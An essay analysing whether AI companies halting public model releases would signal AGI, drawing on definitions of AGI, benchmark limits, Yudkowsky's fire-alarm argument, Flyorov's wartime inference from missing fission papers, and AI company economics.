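# Recognising AGI from observable events: the end of model releases and other proposed signals

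## What a signal of AGI is and why people look for one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, aim to build it. An observable signal of AGI is an event that outsiders can use to infer what an AI system can do without testing it. For example, a company might stop selling access to its newest models, or a country's economic growth might jump. The best-known proposal is the release-cessation test, under which a leading AI company's decision to stop releasing models publicly counts as evidence that it has AGI and is keeping it for its own use.

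People look for such signals because the direct evidence is held by the companies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, point out that the most informative data on how far AI has taken over AI research, such as logs of code changes and internal productivity figures, are proprietary. They want the companies to measure this in a standard way and share the results. They think outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be "far less reliable". That is a fair warning, although it compares signals with disclosure that companies control and can refuse.

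### Definitions

Researchers have used the term AGI for almost three decades without agreeing on what it means. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. Observers today would look for quite different evidence of AGI depending on which definition they used.

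OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a system would meet this definition only if employers preferred it to a person for almost any job. If such a system were in general use, it would visibly affect payrolls, wages and company accounts.

Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, start from cognition instead. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and propose comparing a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could beat the median adult on all ten and still have no visible effect on economic statistics if it cost too much to run or nobody had yet put it to work.

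Other definitions single out one ability. Sarma and colleagues list "recursive self-improvement", meaning systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. Todd thinks this could arrive before AI that can do most other jobs. The signs would appear within a company, in whom it hires and which models it doesn't release, and an economist watching national employment figures could easily miss them.

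Judgements about when AGI will arrive, and whether it already has, depend heavily on the definition used. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and of the full automation of labour by 2116. In early 2026, Todd judged that current models met none of four prominent definitions, while other users of the same models were announcing on X that AGI had arrived. An event can settle such a dispute only if the observer has said beforehand which kind of AGI it is supposed to indicate.

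### Capability, deployment and transformation

Even with a fixed definition, "AGI has arrived" can refer to different moments. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- **Capability existence:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment:** widely used products or workflows incorporate the ability, but broad effects on society have not yet appeared.
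- **Onset of societal transformation:** the ability begins to have measurable effects, at a significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

If the argument behind the release-cessation test is sound, a halt in releases would be evidence of capability, and it could appear while the system was still confined to its developer. A rise in economic growth and a general fall in employment belong to the later stage of transformation. A fall in employment within one occupation especially suited to AI might appear earlier, during deployment.

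The time between the stages is hard to predict. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American manufacturing, where productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help speed up its own adoption. Someone who waits for the growth figures could therefore learn of AGI a few months or many years late.

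The stages can also advance at different speeds. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which capabilities improve quickly inside the laboratories but the economy absorbs them slowly, so outsiders see little until a company decides to deploy them. They also describe the reverse, in which businesses adopt modest improvements so fast that the economy changes substantially. Someone relying on growth and employment figures would miss AGI in the first case and wrongly infer it in the second.

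### Why test scores leave the question open

The obvious alternative to looking for signals is to test the AI systems. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with scored answers, are the main way to track AI progress, but Sarma and colleagues think they track it poorly.

One problem with benchmarks is saturation, when the leading models all score near the top and their results no longer distinguish them. When researchers introduced MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts around 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. Another problem is contamination, when a model may have seen the test questions during its training. Researchers who removed an answer option from MMLU questions found that GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests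 that it had seen at least some of the questions before. Developers can also optimise for the test. Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking of chatbots after tuning it for conversational style, but released a substantially different version to the public.

The ARC-AGI series shows how quickly a benchmark can become too easy, even when its designers tried to prevent this. François Chollet built the first version in 2019 from unfamiliar puzzles that a system could not solve by memorising patterns. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% on the second version, Sarma and colleagues note. A third version followed in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans could solve all its environments and that leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a test setup adapted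 for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

On either figure this is an enormous advance in eight months, but it does not show whether Astra is AGI. The two setups' scores differ by almost 30 points, so it is unclear exactly what the score measures. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing a whole system, including its tools and the software built around the model (its "harness"). They concede that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on the harness, which is awkward, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Solving puzzles also does not establish that a system can do most paid work.

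Lack of access also limits testing, and better test design would not fix this. Outsiders can test only the models they can use, so their scores give no direct information about internal models, which developers use but have not released to the public. A new capability would probably appear first in an internal model.

### The fire-alarm argument

If tests don't settle whether AGI has arrived, some event in the world might. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no such event will come.

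Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in questionnaires while the experimenters piped smoke into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors sat beside a student and ignored it, only 10% did. In five of eight groups of three genuine participants, nobody reported it. If each participant had independently had a 75% chance of reporting it, more than 98% of groups would have produced at least one report. Yudkowsky thinks people fear looking foolish and take one another's outward calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm overcomes this by creating common knowledge, so that everyone knows there is reason to leave and knows that everyone else knows it. It does this even though he thinks an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from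 under a door.

Yudkowsky expects signs of AGI but no unmistakable signal. He thinks the signs will always be open to dispute, because nobody knows in advance how much general intelligence a task requires. Some people once thought that a computer able to win the world chess championship would be a sign that AGI was getting closer. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with techniques that did not generalise easily, which mainly showed that chess needed less generality than those people had supposed. Yudkowsky gave more weight to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, because its methods were more general, but he expected others to disagree and could not prove them wrong.

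He adds that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the leading project knows, while most people judge it by what they know themselves. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first one at the University of Chicago, while people outside the project could still have thought it was decades away. These are selected examples, so they show that experts close to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming, but not how often. Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when fifty years was right.

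Yudkowsky was writing about warnings that AGI is near, whereas a halt in releases would be a sign that it already exists. The same difficulty applies, because outsiders would also argue about what an ambiguous event like this means.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, agrees that shame about looking frightened suppresses caution, but doubts that people usually escape danger, even from fires, through a moment of common knowledge. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat among actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. In her account, alarms help by waking people who are asleep, carrying the authority of an institution, and giving worried people something impersonal to point to, none of which requires a single decisive event. People mostly respond to risks as evidence accumulates and discussion escalates, with a few speaking up early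 despite the embarrassment. Grace also observes that people build fire alarms. They decide before there is a fire how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should then do.

A reader commented under the essay that there is remarkably little evidence of people coordinating ahead of a danger without some mechanism for common knowledge, and offered the response to COVID-19 as a counterexample. This is a serious objection to Grace's hopes that society will act in time. It is a weaker objection to her view of evidence, which is what matters to an individual observer. On that view, a sign can be open to plenty of dispute and still be a reason to change one's mind somewhat.

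### How far a signal should move a belief

An observer who relies on a signal can go wrong in two directions. In a **false alarm**, the signal appears although there is no AGI. In a **miss**, AGI exists although the signal does not appear. A **confounder** is a cause other than AGI that produces the same signal, and the more common the confounders are, the more false alarms there will be. The **likelihood ratio** puts both kinds of error into one number. It is the probability of the signal if AGI exists, divided by its probability if AGI does not exist:

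likelihood ratio = P(signal | AGI) ÷ P(signal | no AGI)

The upper term equals one minus the rate of misses, and the lower term is the rate of false alarms. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, then takes a short form:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Someone who began at odds of 1 to 9 (a probability of 10%) and saw a signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 would move to odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, however dramatic the event.

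An argument of the form "a company with AGI would do this" is therefore incomplete, because it gives only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. The denominator depends on how often companies without AGI do the same thing. If they do it often, the signal is weak evidence even if it never misses. A signal's absence is also evidence, but its strength depends on a different ratio: the probability of no signal when there is AGI, divided by the probability of no signal when there is no AGI. If a signal often misses AGI, its absence is weak evidence against AGI.

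In Yudkowsky's analogy, smoke has a higher likelihood ratio for fire than a fire alarm does, but the alarm is what gets people out of the building. How strongly an event supports a conclusion is separate from how well it gets people to agree on one, and a useful signal of AGI only needs to be strong evidence.

The harder problem is estimating these probabilities. A fire service can count alarms and fires, but there is no comparable record for AGI. Yudkowsky remarked that with a thousand Earths to observe, one could gather statistics on whether a computer winning at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI. With only one Earth, the probability of a signal given AGI has to be estimated by reasoning about motives and incentives. The probability of the same signal without AGI is easier to estimate, because anyone can look up how often the event has happened before and why.

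### Flyorov and the missing papers

In the release-cessation test, people infer something from silence, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did in 1942. Flyorov, who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, was by then a lieutenant in the Red Army. He searched foreign journals for new work on nuclear fission. According to William Ashworth's *Georgy Flyorov* (Linda Hall Library, 2026), he found that nothing on the subject had appeared from Britain, the United States or Germany in two years. Flyorov wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a fission bomb, and that the Soviet Union needed its own bomb programme.

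The silence was informative because physicists had published a great deal about fission before it. In the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York were racing to publish measurements of the neutrons that fission releases. Physicists in separate laboratories and countries do not all lose interest in such an active subject at the same time, and chance would not explain a gap of two years.

Readers abroad could not have noticed a few missing papers on nuclear fission. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard withheld his own reactor calculations in February 1940 and then pressed his colleagues to do the same. Fermi lost his temper at the idea but eventually withheld a crucial measurement, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and could therefore be used in a reactor. The gap in publication became visible only after June 1940, when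 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks, the committee was censoring all American fission research.

Weart's history also shows that war was a confounder. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission and on every other subject remotely of military interest. Fission papers would have disappeared from European journals whether or not anyone was building a bomb. The American silence was better evidence because it began a year and a half before the United States entered the war, and Breit's committee dealt specifically with uranium.

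Even so, the American silence began for a different reason than the one Flyorov inferred. Physicists imposed it on themselves because they feared what Germany might do with their results. The government played no part, and its own uranium committee was then all but inactive. In the summer of 1940, the missing papers were therefore evidence that American physicists took a bomb seriously, but they did not show that anyone was building one. By 1942 work on building one had begun, and Flyorov's conclusion about the Americans and the British was correct.

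Soviet intelligence had better evidence by then. A spy in London had confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Ashworth writes that Stalin promptly did as Flyorov suggested, but other accounts describe a slower response. According to a birthday note on the news site Scientific Russia, the army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Stalin decided in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima, to turn the project into a high-priority industrial effort, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

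## The argument that a company with AGI would stop releasing models

Flyorov could learn something from missing papers because physicists with nothing to hide would have gone on publishing. The release-cessation test relies on a similar expectation about AI companies. They make money by selling access to their models, so a leading company that stopped would need a reason, and AGI might be that reason. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

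1. The company knows that it has AGI.
2. The model earns the company more in private use than on sale.
3. The company can afford to stop selling.
4. Outsiders would notice that it had stopped.
5. Little else would make a leading company stop.

Premises 1 to 4 determine how often AGI would lead to a visible halt, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Premise 5 concerns the denominator, which is how often a halt would happen without AGI.

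To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose premises 1 to 4 each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. The chance that all four held would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the test would miss AGI more often than it detected it. If a company without AGI had a 10% chance of halting releases over the same period, the likelihood ratio would be about 4. An observer who initially gave a 10% probability that the company had AGI would then raise it to about 31% after seeing a halt. If a company without AGI instead had a 40% chance of halting, the ratio would be about 1 and the halt would be almost no evidence of AGI.

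### Who has made the argument

Most people who make the argument are forecasting what AI companies will do. In Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (July 2026), the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz suggested that AI companies might do better commercially by selling products built with their best models than by selling the models. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI companies will use their models to run their own businesses, for instance in financial trading.

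The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the main private use to be automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of the people who develop them. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he worries that the leading companies will stop releasing anything close to the models they use for this research.

Staff at the companies have also discussed a halt to releases, mainly for safety reasons. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a debate within both companies about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some people saw a solution much like the one Kantrowitz described, in which the companies would keep the models and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. According to the same report, the debate was taking place although the internal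 models had not yet far surpassed human intellect.

Predicting that AGI would lead a company to stop releasing models is different from claiming that such a halt would indicate AGI. A few participants in an interview study came closer to the second claim.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers what organisations would do with AI systems that could significantly speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profit organisations.

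Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Field and colleagues also examined whether participants expected companies to publicly release models able to do AI research. Of the 20 who addressed this clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers, for example that it would depend on the company. Participants generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public and from commercial customers, though not necessarily from government agencies.

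The researchers counted how many interviews included each reason:

| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Models stay internal | Releasing them would help competitors | 12 |
| Models stay internal | Compute is limited, and research needs it | 10 |
| Models stay internal | Others could misuse, copy or distil them | 6 |
| Public release | Companies need revenue and investment | 10 |
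| Public release | Governments would step in to prevent secrecy | 7 |
| Public release | Some companies' business models or cultures favour openness | 6 |
| Public release | Customers can find valuable specialised uses | 4 |
| Public release | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

A participant could give reasons on both sides, so these counts are not votes. Reasons for release came up slightly more often than reasons against it (30 times to 28), even though more than twice as many participants expected the models to stay internal as expected them to be released.

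The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues found participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI and through personal contacts, so people who take automated AI research seriously are probably over-represented, although the researchers tried to include contrarians. One author devised the categories, and the AI model Claude sorted the transcripts into positions. Nobody measured whether a second human coder would have agreed. The questions were about models that speed up AI research, not AGI.

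Two participants said, without being prompted, that a decision to keep models internal would itself be a milestone. A forecasting researcher said that companies using very advanced systems only internally would indicate a "fast takeoff", meaning a rapid rise in AI capabilities. This is close to the idea that a company with AGI would stop releasing models. But only a minority of participants suggested it, and it concerns the automation of AI research, so it would apply to AGI only under some definitions.

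### Would the company know that it had AGI?

Unlike outsiders, people inside a company can use the model freely and see how much of the company's work it does. But they have the same problem defining AGI as everyone else. One participant in the study by Field and colleagues observed that the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it matches the abstract danger people worry about. Another, a scientist at a leading AI company, expected self-improving AI to develop gradually rather than appear suddenly when somebody gets it working. If ability grows in small steps, there may be no particular model at which managers have to conclude that they have AGI.

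Insiders also misjudge their own models. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Dwarkesh Patel's subtitle for *Noam Brown* (2026), his interview with the AI researcher, is about never again wanting to "underestimate the AI".

A company may even restrict a new model among its own staff, and so learn about it more slowly. OpenAI had not yet deployed its Astra model widely inside the company in August 2026, according to Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Dylan Patel* (2026), a conversation with Dwarkesh Patel. (The two are not related.)

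A defender of the test can reply that the company doesn't need to decide whether it has AGI. It only needs to see that keeping a model is worth more than selling access to it, which it could learn from its accounts and research schedules. I think this reply works, but it changes what a halt in releases would show. The company might keep a model simply because it was very good at AI research, and only an observer who defines AGI as recursive self-improvement would accept that as evidence of AGI.

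### Would the model earn more in private use?

The simplest argument for keeping AGI private is a thought experiment about a "build-anything machine", an AI system that can reliably write any software. A fast programmer who charges $100 an hour and writes 400 working lines in an eight-hour day costs $2 a line. OpenAI once sold the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT, for about $0.00002 a line, a hundred thousand times less. The low price made sense because the model's code was much less reliable. A company whose model was as reliable as the programmer could earn far more by selling finished software, including rivals to Adobe's or Salesforce's products, than by selling the model's output.

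Keeping the model private has less of an advantage over selling access than the comparison suggests. The company could raise the price of access, although *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* argues that it probably could not raise it much, because customers can switch easily and competitors can catch up in 6 to 12 months. The price of software would also fall once the AGI was producing it in quantity. Dylan Patel notes that a million new software engineers would lower the cost of a software engineer.

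Keeping a model private has a clearer benefit when its ability is worth more if fewer people have it. Suppose a model reads company earnings reports better than any trader. If only one firm has the model, it can buy undervalued shares before the price rises. If ten firms have it, they bid against one another, the price rises almost at once, and their combined profit is smaller than the one firm's would have been.

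The essay on AI companies' profits treats the total value of such an edge as inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. If a single firm would make V from the edge, n firms would make V/n between them, or V/n² each. Ten firms would make V/10 in total, so an AI company that sold the model to all ten could charge them, in total, at most a tenth of what it might have made by trading alone.

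The inverse proportion is an assumption that doesn't hold for many uses of AI. A hospital that summarises patients' records with a model loses nothing when another hospital does the same. Trading is also a limited market. According to the essay, the industry's net trading revenue is about $200 billion a year. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would have to win about a third of all trading revenue to match its sales.

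A company could also keep a model mostly exclusive by selling it to a single customer. Dylan Patel says the trading firm Jane Street has an exclusive contract with OpenAI for a very fast mode of GPT-5.6. If a company sold a whole model on such terms, the public would see releases stop even though the company was still selling.

**Compute.** A company can't run experiments on chips that are serving customers. One participant in the interview study, a former researcher at a leading AI company, guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries, which would mean that compute used for research returns ten times its cost. By Dylan Patel's figures, selling to customers returns less, roughly three to five times the cost. He puts the base cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt.

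But revenue can buy more compute. In Dylan Patel's example, $10 spent on serving customers brings in $50, and the company can spend the profit on training. Selling then lets the company do more research, if there is compute to buy and the company can wait for it. It usually has to wait, because buyers sign contracts for most compute well before it is built. A company that expected a decisive advantage within months might prefer to use the chips it already had for research.

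Dylan Patel estimates that AI companies have devoted about 60% of their compute to research and training and 40% to inference (running finished models). He expects the share for inference to shrink, and thinks the only reason to keep it so large is to pay for more training. This supports the idea of a gradual shift towards private use, but not a complete halt to releases while sales still pay for growth.

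Models can also produce training material for their successors. When a reasoning model solves a hard problem after many false starts, its developer can delete the false starts and train the next model on what remains. Compute used to serve customers is unavailable for this work, and a company may not be allowed to train on its business customers' sessions. Even so, OpenAI sold access to o1-pro, an expensive reasoning model, when it could have reserved the model for producing training data.

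Kantrowitz argued in Big Technology that an AI company's best strategy depends on how far ahead it is. If one or two companies have a long lead, they should sell their models at a high mark-up. If several companies are level, competition lowers the price of models, and the profit comes from products built on them. Kantrowitz thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had a narrow lead, and that their best move might be to keep their strongest models to themselves and use them to build products that competitors could not match with older technology. Both companies were already selling such products, including Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

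This is a problem for the release-cessation test, because a company that alone had AGI would presumably have a long lead, and on Kantrowitz's account it should sell its models. A company has the most reason to hoard its models when rivals are close behind, whether or not it has AGI. Kantrowitz also recognised that withholding the best models would probably destroy the companies' revenue from their APIs, the services that let customers' software use a model for a fee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had disavowed the idea that same week.

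The economic principle of comparative advantage gives a reason to expect AI companies to keep selling. Producers gain by specialising in what they do relatively best and trading for the rest, even if one of them is better at everything. AI companies know much more about developing AI than about insurance or drug trials. A scientist at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that there were "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world instead of trying to automate all of it.

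Dylan Patel thinks Jane Street makes far more from Anthropic's models than Anthropic makes in profit from selling them, and that Meta does too, by using them to improve its advertising. This is consistent with the argument, since an AI company might think it could take those profits for itself. But Jane Street also contributes capital and trading experience, and Meta contributes billions of users. If a customer can make more from a model than its developer could by using the model itself, there is a price at which both gain from a sale.

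AGI would weaken this objection, because the model could supply most of the expertise the company lacked, though it could not immediately supply a banking licence, a sales force or regulators' approval for a drug. A company can buy some of what it needs. Anthropic, for example, acquired Coefficient Bio, which might help it discover medicines. AI research is still the most plausible private use, because the companies already have the expertise, need no new customers, and lose directly when a competitor does it faster.

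### How faster AI research changes the incentives

Dwarkesh Patel argues that the cost of releasing the best models will rise as AI research speeds up, while the benefit falls.

Part of the argument is that releasing a model takes extra work. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards against misuse, design interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for tasks that customers want but AI research doesn't require, such as designing slides. All this takes effort away from developing the next model. The resulting delay hardly matters when progress is slow, but it matters a lot when a few months' progress could decide who leads.

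A company might also use its models privately, instead of releasing them, to avoid a political reaction. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI is only a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs completely. If each new release threatened another group of workers, the public or the government might object.

The benefit of releasing models falls because a company that expects to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) can earn much more by getting there first than by selling a little more of what it has now. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes figures that Dwarkesh Patel uses to show how far this has gone, taken from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimates that Anthropic accounts for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of the company's compute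 goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude.

These estimates are consistent with Dylan Patel's. If 60% of compute goes to research and training, and Anthropic uses a third of the remaining 40% itself, then it uses about 73% of its compute internally. The agreement is only modest support, since both are outsiders' estimates and may draw on the same information.

Some of the extra work would be necessary even without a release. Dwarkesh Patel himself argues that a company must solve the problems of making a model safe for the public before it can trust the model to build its successor. If monitoring can't stop a model from helping a customer make a weapon, the company has little reason to trust the monitoring when the model works on the company's own systems. A careful company would therefore save less work than a reckless one by keeping its model private.

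If the argument is right, the gap between internal and public models would widen, but releases would not stop at any particular moment. To prevent even that gap, Dwarkesh Patel proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. Under such a rule, a company that wanted to use AGI for further AI research would have to release it first, so the release-cessation test would not detect it.

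### Could the company afford to stop selling?

A company that stopped releasing models now would give up a great deal of money. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Pejic reports that it was $17 billion by the third quarter of 2026.

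Anthropic also has large reserves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing before it listed its shares, puts its funds at $131 billion. The listing and a private share sale alongside it then raised $107 billion, according to Pejic. Together these sums equal 14 quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But Anthropic had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute, more than three times its reserves. It could probably survive a long halt, but not while expanding as planned.

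OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. Pejic puts its operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, but notes that the two companies' accounting differs. Google has its own chips, a cloud business, and large revenues from other businesses. Some participants in the interview study thought that research groups within large technology companies could more easily keep models internal than companies that depend on selling access.

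An observer should infer more from a halt if the company relies heavily on income from its models. Google would lose only a small part of its income if it stopped selling a model, so it might do so for a minor reason. OpenAI would need a much stronger reason to stop by choice.

A start-up founder in the interview study thought people overestimated the chance of secrecy, because AI companies had to keep raising money and showing investors that revenue was growing. Later evidence partly supports this. Anthropic's executives had to reassure major investors because growth had slowed in the third quarter, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*.

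Investors might still accept a halt if they expected AGI to earn more. Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel about a hypothetical listed company that moves another 2 of its 20 gigawatts of compute from customers to training. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion, the company would forgo $200 billion. Dylan Patel thought executives and boards would choose to build AGI anyway, because they would consider it far more profitable.

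Anthropic's shareholders would have limited power to object if it stopped releasing models. Mowshowitz reads the filing as leaving the founders largely in control indefinitely and making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. Shareholders could sell their shares, but the company would keep the money it had already raised. A company that still needed new investment would be less free to stop releases.

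If one company stopped selling, its competitors could take its customers and spend the revenue on catching up. Dylan Patel points out that companies that withhold their best models earn less per megawatt, and so can't outbid others for new compute.

Patience (2026), in *Edition 15* of a newsletter on AI, argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what AI companies can charge even without winning much of the market. Lower prices mean that a company gives up less by stopping releases, but its customers can switch to open-weight models and may not come back.

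Without an agreement, the leading companies are unlikely to all stop releasing models. Suppose it costs $10 million to put a model on sale. A single seller would take in $100 million, while several sellers would compete until each only covered its running costs and lost the $10 million. The companies would all be better off if none sold than if all did. But if nobody else were selling, any one of them could make $90 million by starting. In reality, the temptation would be even greater, because the first seller could also build up a loyal base of customers.

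### Would outsiders notice?

A company that withholds its best model can recover some of the lost revenue by selling a weaker one. In distillation, the developer has a strong model answer a very large number of questions, then trains a smaller model to give similar answers. The smaller model is cheaper to run and keeps much of the strong model's ability. Competitors can also distil a public model by paying for its answers, which gives the developer another reason to withhold its strong model. A doctoral student in the study by Field and colleagues expected companies to keep their large models for both reasons and to sell cheaper models distilled from them.

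The public might then see no halt. The company could keep announcing new models at its usual pace, and each might be better than the last because it came from a stronger internal model. If the company was far enough ahead, even its distilled model could be the best on the market.

Distillation therefore makes it easier for a company to afford to keep its best model secret, because it can still sell weaker ones, but those sales also make the secrecy harder for outsiders to notice. The release-cessation test could define a halt as the end of all releases or as the end of releases of the company's best model, and neither definition works well. Anyone could see all releases end, but a company with AGI would have little reason to stop selling weaker models. It would have more reason to withhold its best model, but outsiders could not tell this from the list of models on sale.

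Outsiders also learn about internal models in other ways. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies also publicise what their unreleased models can do, as Anthropic did when one of its mathematicians used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In three of the interviews in the 2025 study, participants doubted that companies could keep an advantage secret for long, since staff change jobs, spies steal information and competitors make the same discoveries.

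A proof shows that a model is exceptionally good at mathematics, but not that it could do an accountant's job. A company that wanted secrecy could also stop publishing such results. The secret would be easier to keep if AI systems did most of the company's research, because fewer people would need to know how well it was going.

Dylan Patel infers that Anthropic has been moving compute from customers to research, because the company adds more compute each month while its monthly revenue gains have levelled off. Lower prices or weaker demand could also explain this pattern. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, outsiders can repeat the comparison with each set of quarterly accounts.

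Outsiders would take time to recognise even a complete halt, because they could not distinguish it from the normal gap between major releases until the next model was overdue. If automated AI research were moving quickly, the company's internal models could improve a great deal in the meantime.

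## Commercial and organisational reasons for withholding a model

Companies often withhold models for reasons other than AGI, so even a halt that everybody noticed would be weak evidence of AGI. Companies without AGI have delayed or withdrawn models that cost too much to run or turned out worse than expected. Others have run short of chips or lost their staff, and one planned from the start to sell nothing for years. Most of these cases concern a single model, usually the company's largest, rather than an end to all releases.

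### A model that costs too much to serve

A company pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time a customer uses it, and larger models need more computation for each word. Companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In late 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens from its largest model, Claude 3 Opus, $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. If a smaller model does nearly as well, few customers will pay the higher price for the large one.

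OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest and best model for chat, but warned in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) that it might not offer the model through its API in the long term, because it had to balance serving current models against building new ones. It charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of its standard model, GPT-4o, according to figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI's expensive GPT-4.5 might vanish from the API, leaving developers in limbo*. Altman said at the time that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run AI models, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*.

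In April, OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July because the new GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many important tasks and much cheaper, at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, against 38.0% for GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5 did better on some of OpenAI's other tests, including graduate-level science questions (69.5% against 66.3%) and difficult instructions (54.0% against 49.1%). OpenAI therefore withdrew a model from paying developers even though it was better in some ways than its replacement. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* reported that individual users could still choose GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT.

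OpenAI's reasons for withdrawing GPT-4.5 were public. At launch, it had published the model's prices and its doubts about continuing to offer it, and it gave developers three months' notice of the withdrawal. Outsiders had also been able to use GPT-4.5 for months, so they knew it was not AGI. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, said that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better on most problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). OpenAI at first described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" in its technical paper but deleted the line within hours, Fortune (2025) reported.

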